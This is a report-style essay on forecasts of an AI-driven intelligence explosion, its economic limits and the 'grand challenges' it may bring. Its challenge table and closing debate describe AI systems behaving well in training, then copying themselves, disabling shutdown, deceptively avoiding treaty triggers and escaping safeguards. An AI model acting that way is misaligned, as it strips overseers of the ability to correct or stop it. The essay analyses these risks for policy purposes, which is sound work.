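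Erdil and Barnett still expect very fast growth, perhaps ten times today's rate or more. They think it will come from automating work throughout the economy, which would pay for more equipment and infrastructure, including what experiments need. They mainly disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse about how the growth would come about. In their account, physical inputs would be growing before AI had fully taken over research.

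### How fast people adopt new technology

An invention raises productivity only once people use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption will be slow wherever mistakes can have serious consequences, even if AI itself improves arbitrarily fast. They examined about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old techniques. One newer tool, for predicting sepsis in hospital patients, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years because each stage of testing had to be safe before a larger one could begin. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar limits on learning that requires experiments on people or organisations.

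The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, and that they can often bypass institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the slow progress of self-driving cars may only show that those systems needed too much data.

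This is a good answer for software, which a doctor can use without asking the hospital. It is weaker for drugs, because a system that learns quickly from data must still wait for patients to respond to treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, but concedes that factories face higher barriers. If so, dangerous inventions could spread well before ordinary productivity reflected a century of progress.

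### Science and productivity in 2026

The fields that need the least equipment have moved fastest. In mathematics, AI has produced other results besides the hundreds that OpenAI posted in October 2026. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) lists AI solutions to the Navier-Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, the Jacobian conjecture, and several problems posed by Paul Erdős. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund meeting that all of science would soon speed up.

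His laboratory evidence is more preliminary. Researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find drug candidates, and AI systems are increasingly able to operate laboratory equipment remotely. Remote operation matters most to the forecast because it would let AI do some of the physical work that research needs.

Medicine has yet to show a comparable result. AIAIAI.FYI found no drug discovered or designed by AI with full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration as of October 2026. The closest was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but its status as an AI drug is disputed because its developer combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a drop from more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. He attributes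 it to good ideas becoming harder to find. AI could help find them, but only trials can show whether they work in patients.

AI's effects are even less visible in the wider economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), a Harvard economist and former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, says he believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He finds much clearer effects on demand, from data centre construction and rising share prices. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also judge AI's effect on productivity to be small so far, and they attribute the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

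Furman's own forecast is far below a century in a decade. Interviewed for *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he predicted that annual growth in American labour productivity would rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some in Silicon Valley imagine. He estimated that only about a tenth of firms had worked out how to get large gains from AI. The economist Ilian Mihov told the same outlet that, by his calculations, total factor productivity (TFP) contributed nothing to productivity growth in 2024 and 2025, and that TFP had since fallen.

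None of this is strong evidence for or against the forecast, because both sides expect uneven progress before parity. MacAskill and Moorhouse predict that mathematics will advance faster than drug development, and they too treat people as a weak link until parity. Jones and Tonetti expect the same pattern because AI has automated only some of the economy's tasks. Mathematics is also weak evidence about substitution, since it already needed hardly any physical inputs.

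### Robots that build factories

The examples so far have kept physical inputs fixed, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an industrial explosion to make them grow rapidly too. Robots directed by AI would mine materials, assemble more robots, and build factories and power stations. Some of that output could go into laboratories.

The speed depends on how quickly this equipment can reproduce itself. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, automated factories take two years to build copies of themselves, and three quarters of them are doing so at any time, so their number doubles about every two and a half years. In another, a $100,000 robot works around the clock in place of people who earn $50,000 a year. It works about five times an employee's hours and pays for itself in under six months. That payback time overstates how fast robots could multiply, because each additional robot would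 earn less as robots became common, and a factory would still have to build each new one. MacAskill and Moorhouse think doubling times of a few years or even months are plausible. They suggest that days or weeks might eventually be possible, since fruit flies can double their mass in less than a week.

With growth like this, the forecast could hold even if thought and physical inputs are strong complements. If physical inputs to research doubled every year from the start, the 18 years of progress in the earlier example would become about 110. If they doubled every two and a half years, as in the factory example, the total would be about 40. Both figures are this report's own calculations.

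The difficulty is getting started, since MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that people would have to help build the first capable robots and that growth would be relatively gradual at first. They compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots in early 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. If physical inputs stayed fixed for five years and then doubled annually, the strong-complements case would yield fewer than 40 years of progress in the decade. Relying on robots is also somewhat circular, because the technology explosion is supposed to produce them but, on this view, needs them to get going. This would be less of a problem if robotics were itself one of the fields that advanced quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could be, because they see robot control as mainly a matter of better algorithms and more training, much of it in simulation.

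MacAskill and Moorhouse expect costs to fall as production grows, as with solar panels, whose price drops by about 20% each time cumulative production doubles. At that rate, going from about 100,000 humanoid robots to about 10 billion would cut their price by 97.5%. Permits and regulation could still delay construction, but they argue that waiting would be enormously damaging, both economically and militarily, and that a single country that waived its permit rules could soon have most of the world's industry.

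## The grand challenges and which of them can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling "significantly affects the value of present and future life". Examples from the past century include nuclear weapons, environmental damage and industrial animal farming. They expect a century of progress in ten years to bring a similar range of challenges, with about a tenth of the time to deal with them, since people would not think or negotiate any faster. Physical limits would slow some inventions much more than others. An AI-run propaganda campaign needs no new factories, so it could arrive even if the decade fell well short of a century's progress.

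Speed is most dangerous when nobody can undo the result. Institutions mostly learn by trial and error: a legislature passes a law, sees what goes wrong and amends it. This fails if the first mistake starts a war or leaves a dictator with no need for anyone's support. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not predict disaster, and point out that the last century left people richer and freer despite its tragedies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* groups the challenges under ten headings:

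| Challenge | One way it could happen | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems behave well in training, then copy themselves and disable the means of shutting them down | No, it could come before any aligned superintelligence |
| Highly destructive technologies | Someone secretly builds an armed, insect-sized drone for every person alive, all of which would fit in one large aircraft hangar | Mostly no, but nanotechnology can |
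| Concentration of power | A leader replaces soldiers and police with robots that never refuse an order | No |
| Value lock-in | A regime keeps replacing its AI officials with fresh copies of one loyal model | Mostly no, but technology for reshaping people's preferences can |
| AI agents and digital minds | Every AI instance gets a vote, and power passes to whichever system copies itself fastest | No, early laws may last |
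| Space governance | The first country to reach other star systems holds them indefinitely | Settlement can, but the rules for it can't |
| Competitive pressures | Countries that skip safety precautions grow faster, and careful ones copy them | No |
| Epistemic disruption | AI supplies fluent, personally targeted arguments for any falsehood | No |
| Abundance | Nearly all the new wealth goes to owners of capital and land | Agreements to share it can't |
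| Unknown unknowns | A discovery in physics or ethics overturns existing plans | Nobody can prepare for the details, but better decision-making would help |

"Epistemic disruption" means changes in how well a society reasons, for better or worse. Abundance is on the list because missing a large benefit would also be a failure. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't say whether abundance and unknown unknowns can wait, so the last two answers are based on their other arguments.

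Some of these challenges depend on the industrial explosion as well as on advanced AI. The destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s, and a much larger industrial base could multiply nuclear arsenals again. Waste heat from peaceful industry could also do great harm. Fusion plants producing half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Slow industrial growth would reduce these dangers, but not those from persuasion and surveillance.

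### Leaving the rest to superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against the view that alignment is the only problem worth working on now. The view holds that a misaligned superintelligence would take over, so the other challenges would no longer matter, and that an aligned one could solve them better than people could.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" accepts that some work can wait for more capable AI. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for drug candidates by hand today will find them only a few years sooner. But waiting works only if the AI arrives in time and the people who control it want to use it for that work.

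Power grabs are the clearest case where waiting could fail. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. AI systems that obeyed one leader would remove that check. The plotters could be politicians already in office, employees of the company that built a country's automated forces, or foreign hackers. They would not need superintelligence to take power, and they would control it once it arrived. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger comes earlier than AI takeover, because AI could more easily help willing people who already have some power than seize power by itself. Progress on alignment would not remove the danger, since an AI perfectly aligned with its owner would help that owner seize power.

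Persuasion is another challenge that may not wait, because MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI might well be able to disrupt a society's collective reasoning before anyone can use AI to govern persuasive systems competently. By their rough figures, people spend about ten billion dollars a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising. Advertisers can also quickly test which messages work.

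Persuasive AI can also correct mistaken beliefs. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months.

They also worry about the opposite reaction, that people who know AI can argue well for anything might stop listening to arguments, including sound ones.

### Rules that take years to make

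The chance to shape some other challenges comes well before the challenges themselves. The norms countries are setting now for autonomous weapons could affect how many drones they build later. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives also usually serve for years, so those in office when superintelligence arrives will probably still be there for the most important decisions. They will rely largely on what they already know, because they will have little time to learn.

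MacAskill and Moorhouse's main example of a closing window is space. Russia's territory grew fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because of its better weapons, and that land is largely why Russia is still powerful. Space offers far more resources, since Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. The first country to build industry there could come to dominate the others without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had remained almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

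Their source for the date was *UNISPACE IV* (2024), a discussion paper by the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA). It proposed a conference in Vienna in 2027 and said member states could consider drafting a declaration, but it did not propose a new treaty. UNOOSA's draft plan for the conference, *UNISPACE IV negotiating document*, listed space resources among the topics and suggested meeting from 12 to 23 July 2027.

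By mid-2026, governments had not even agreed to hold the conference. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting* (2026), the chair notes broad support for it but puts off the decision for further talks. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reported that the committee, which has 110 member states and decides only by consensus, also could not adopt its own report, which left it without an agreed agenda for 2027. One dispute was over the phrase "developing countries", which the United States rejected and China and several others wanted to keep.

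A major agreement by 2027 now looks unlikely, so the window MacAskill and Moorhouse described may stay open longer than they expected. But the delay supports their point about lead times, because a committee that spent two years without deciding whether to hold a conference would be very unlikely to manage to write rules for asteroid mining during a technology explosion.

### Deals before the winner is known

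Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this uncertainty a "veil of ignorance", a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society.

Suppose that the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence and neither is sure of winning. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources with a 20% chance of controlling all of it. The expected share is the same, but the guarantee is better for anyone who values each additional slice less than the one before. For example, if value rises with the square root of the share, the two options are worth

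guarantee: √0.2 ≈ 0.45

gamble: 0.2 × √1 = 0.2

Both countries can therefore gain by promising to share before either has won. Afterward, the winner has everything and no selfish reason to give any of it up.

The incentive to make the deal would weaken well before anyone won. By the same formula, a country with an 80% chance of winning gains only about 12% by trading that chance for a guaranteed 80% share. At 95%, the gain is under 3%. A government that mainly wants to dominate its rival might reject the deal from the start.

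The loser also needs a way to hold the winner to its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this would be very challenging. They suggest that AI could help, perhaps through treaties that verifiably restrict what each side's automated forces can do, though AI good enough to enforce such a treaty might arrive only when the race is nearly over. The two also list this technology as a danger under value lock-in, because it could bind countries to agreements that all sides later regret.

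The argument applies within countries too. Almost everyone in the United States might now support rules to stop a tiny group from taking control of the government. Once it becomes clear who stands to gain that much power from AI, those people will have reason to oppose such rules.

### Getting help sooner, and what can wait

Even if superintelligence could eventually deal with a challenge, early work can affect when the help comes and who gets it. Researchers could collect the data a useful system will need, or prepare well-defined questions for it. Getting help a few months sooner would matter a great deal if AI were doing years of work in that time. Governments could remove procurement and privacy rules that would keep officials from using AI. Leaders may still ignore good advice from AI, just as they often choose human advisers for loyalty over expertise.

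MacAskill and Moorhouse name only two technologies that can mostly wait. One is nanotechnology, the ability to build materials and machines atom by atom. The other is technology for reshaping preferences, which a religious believer might use to make their own faith, or their children's, almost unshakeable. Both will probably come late in the technology explosion, when there should be plenty of AI help. MacAskill and Moorhouse would still like a few people to develop expertise in them, in case either affects the other challenges.

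Deciding which challenges can wait depends on guessing the order of inventions correctly, which is hard for nanotechnology. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe synthetic biology as one possible route to it, and an engineered organism could be dangerous long before anyone builds a machine that can print any material.

### What to do now

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he calls his field "AGI preparedness", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches people at most mental work. Most of his and Moorhouse's proposals aim to improve decision-making in general, which would also help with unforeseen problems. They want developers to build AI tools that check claims, make forecasts and advise on policy, and governments to let officials use them. In early 2025, British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the best publicly available models.

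Forethought's paper also recommends that companies improve their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. For example, a system might have instructions both to uphold the US Constitution and to obey the president. Its developers should decide in advance how sure it must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses. If systems refused to help with extreme power grabs, including legal ones, a would-be dictator would lose an important tool. Machine-learning researchers could also apply pressure by refusing to work for companies that cross certain lines, but only until AI can do their jobs.

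One proposal is a space treaty that could require broad international consent for missions beyond the Solar System, or restrict resource claims once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest giving AI systems that might be conscious the rights to own property and make contracts, and requiring that these systems be able to refuse tasks for good reasons. Such rights could give AI systems peaceful alternatives to seizing power, but could also give them more power to use in a takeover. For now, MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly recommend research into which rights would be wise.

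Because each advance in AI may look modest, Forethought also suggests agreeing in advance on a trigger point for the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic vary widely, which suggests that this would be difficult to measure.

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposed an "intelligence explosion convention", a fuller plan built around such a trigger. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when AI had crossed the threshold. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month at that point and host a convention. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates, and together they would draft treaties on matters such as new weapons, space resources and the rights of digital beings. MacAskill argues that this would turn a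 gradual acceleration into a definite event, at a time when AI could already help the delegates think.

A month is very short for writing treaties, though he expects planning for the convention to get much of the work done beforehand. He concedes that the plan would not help if the explosion took only days or weeks, and that a country leading by only a few months might not be able to spare a month.

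In another note, which Forethought summarises, MacAskill argues that international projects should limit only the most dangerous AI abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. He is unsure whether this is technically possible. His Forethought page, *William MacAskill*, also lists *Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness*, with Moorhouse, and *The importance of AI character*, with Tom Davidson, both from March 2026.

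### Slowing down, or starting early

MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss slowing the intelligence explosion. A country with a large enough lead could proceed carefully through the fastest stage. Mandatory safety tests before release would also slow development, but they would probably need international agreement, because otherwise they would help the countries that ignored them.

Forethought's most disputed idea is to start the intelligence explosion earlier so that it lasts longer. If developers found more of the possible improvements to algorithms now, fewer would be left when AI took over the research. The software feedback loop would then run out of improvements sooner, and the fastest period would be less extreme.

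In the online discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a commenter called Greg described this as "a terrible and reckless idea", because nobody knows at what point AI starts to improve itself rapidly. One of the two authors agreed that it would be reckless if it made such an explosion sooner or more likely by accident, and called for better monitoring. This is a large concession, because developers would need to know how close the feedback loop was before they could safely speed up, and current measurements are too uncertain to show this.

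Greg also complained that the paper treats an intelligence explosion as inevitable and never mentions a pause or a moratorium. The author replied that its recommendations apply if an explosion happens but do not assume that one must, and that perhaps they should have said more about pausing. He doubted that a general moratorium was more feasible than "if-then" agreements, which take effect when some condition is met. Greg had objected that a dangerous system might escape before anyone confirmed that the condition had been met. The author accepted that a deceptive AI could avoid triggering an agreement, but said that most of the agreements he had in mind were about other challenges. MacAskill's convention faces the same problem, and he wants the threshold set before there is a serious risk of takeover.

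### Whether takeover outweighs everything else

Greg's deeper objection was that nobody has shown that people can align superintelligence at all. He put the chance of takeover at about 90% and concluded that the only sensible course was not to build superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a similar position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website offers *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose signatories would act together to prevent the creation of superintelligence "under present conditions".

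Part of the disagreement is about how reliable safeguards must be. Greg thought that superintelligence would need a failure rate of about one in ten trillion, while current methods fail more than once in a thousand tries. Another commenter replied that a misaligned system would probably get only hundreds or thousands of real chances to escape, so 90% to 99% reliability might be enough. But even at 99%, a system with several hundred independent chances would almost certainly succeed at least once. That level of reliability would therefore be enough only if developers caught an early attempt and used what they learned to prevent the next.

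Moorhouse answered the objection with some arithmetic. Suppose that one person puts the chance of takeover at 60% and another at 1%. If the two agree on everything else, the first should value work against takeover 60 times as highly as the second does. Work on the other challenges pays off only if there is no takeover, so the first person should value it

40 / 99 ≈ 0.4

times as highly as the second. Even a large disagreement about takeover makes a fairly modest difference to the value of the other work. At Greg's 90%, the ratio falls to about 0.1.

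Greg replied that the other work was worth even less than this. If the only way to avoid takeover is not to build superintelligence, most surviving worlds will not have it, and preparations for its consequences would be wasted. This is a good argument about challenges such as interstellar settlement, which a ban would postpone. It is weaker for armed drones, automated police and persuasive chatbots, because these require much less than superintelligence and a treaty that banned only superintelligence would not stop them.
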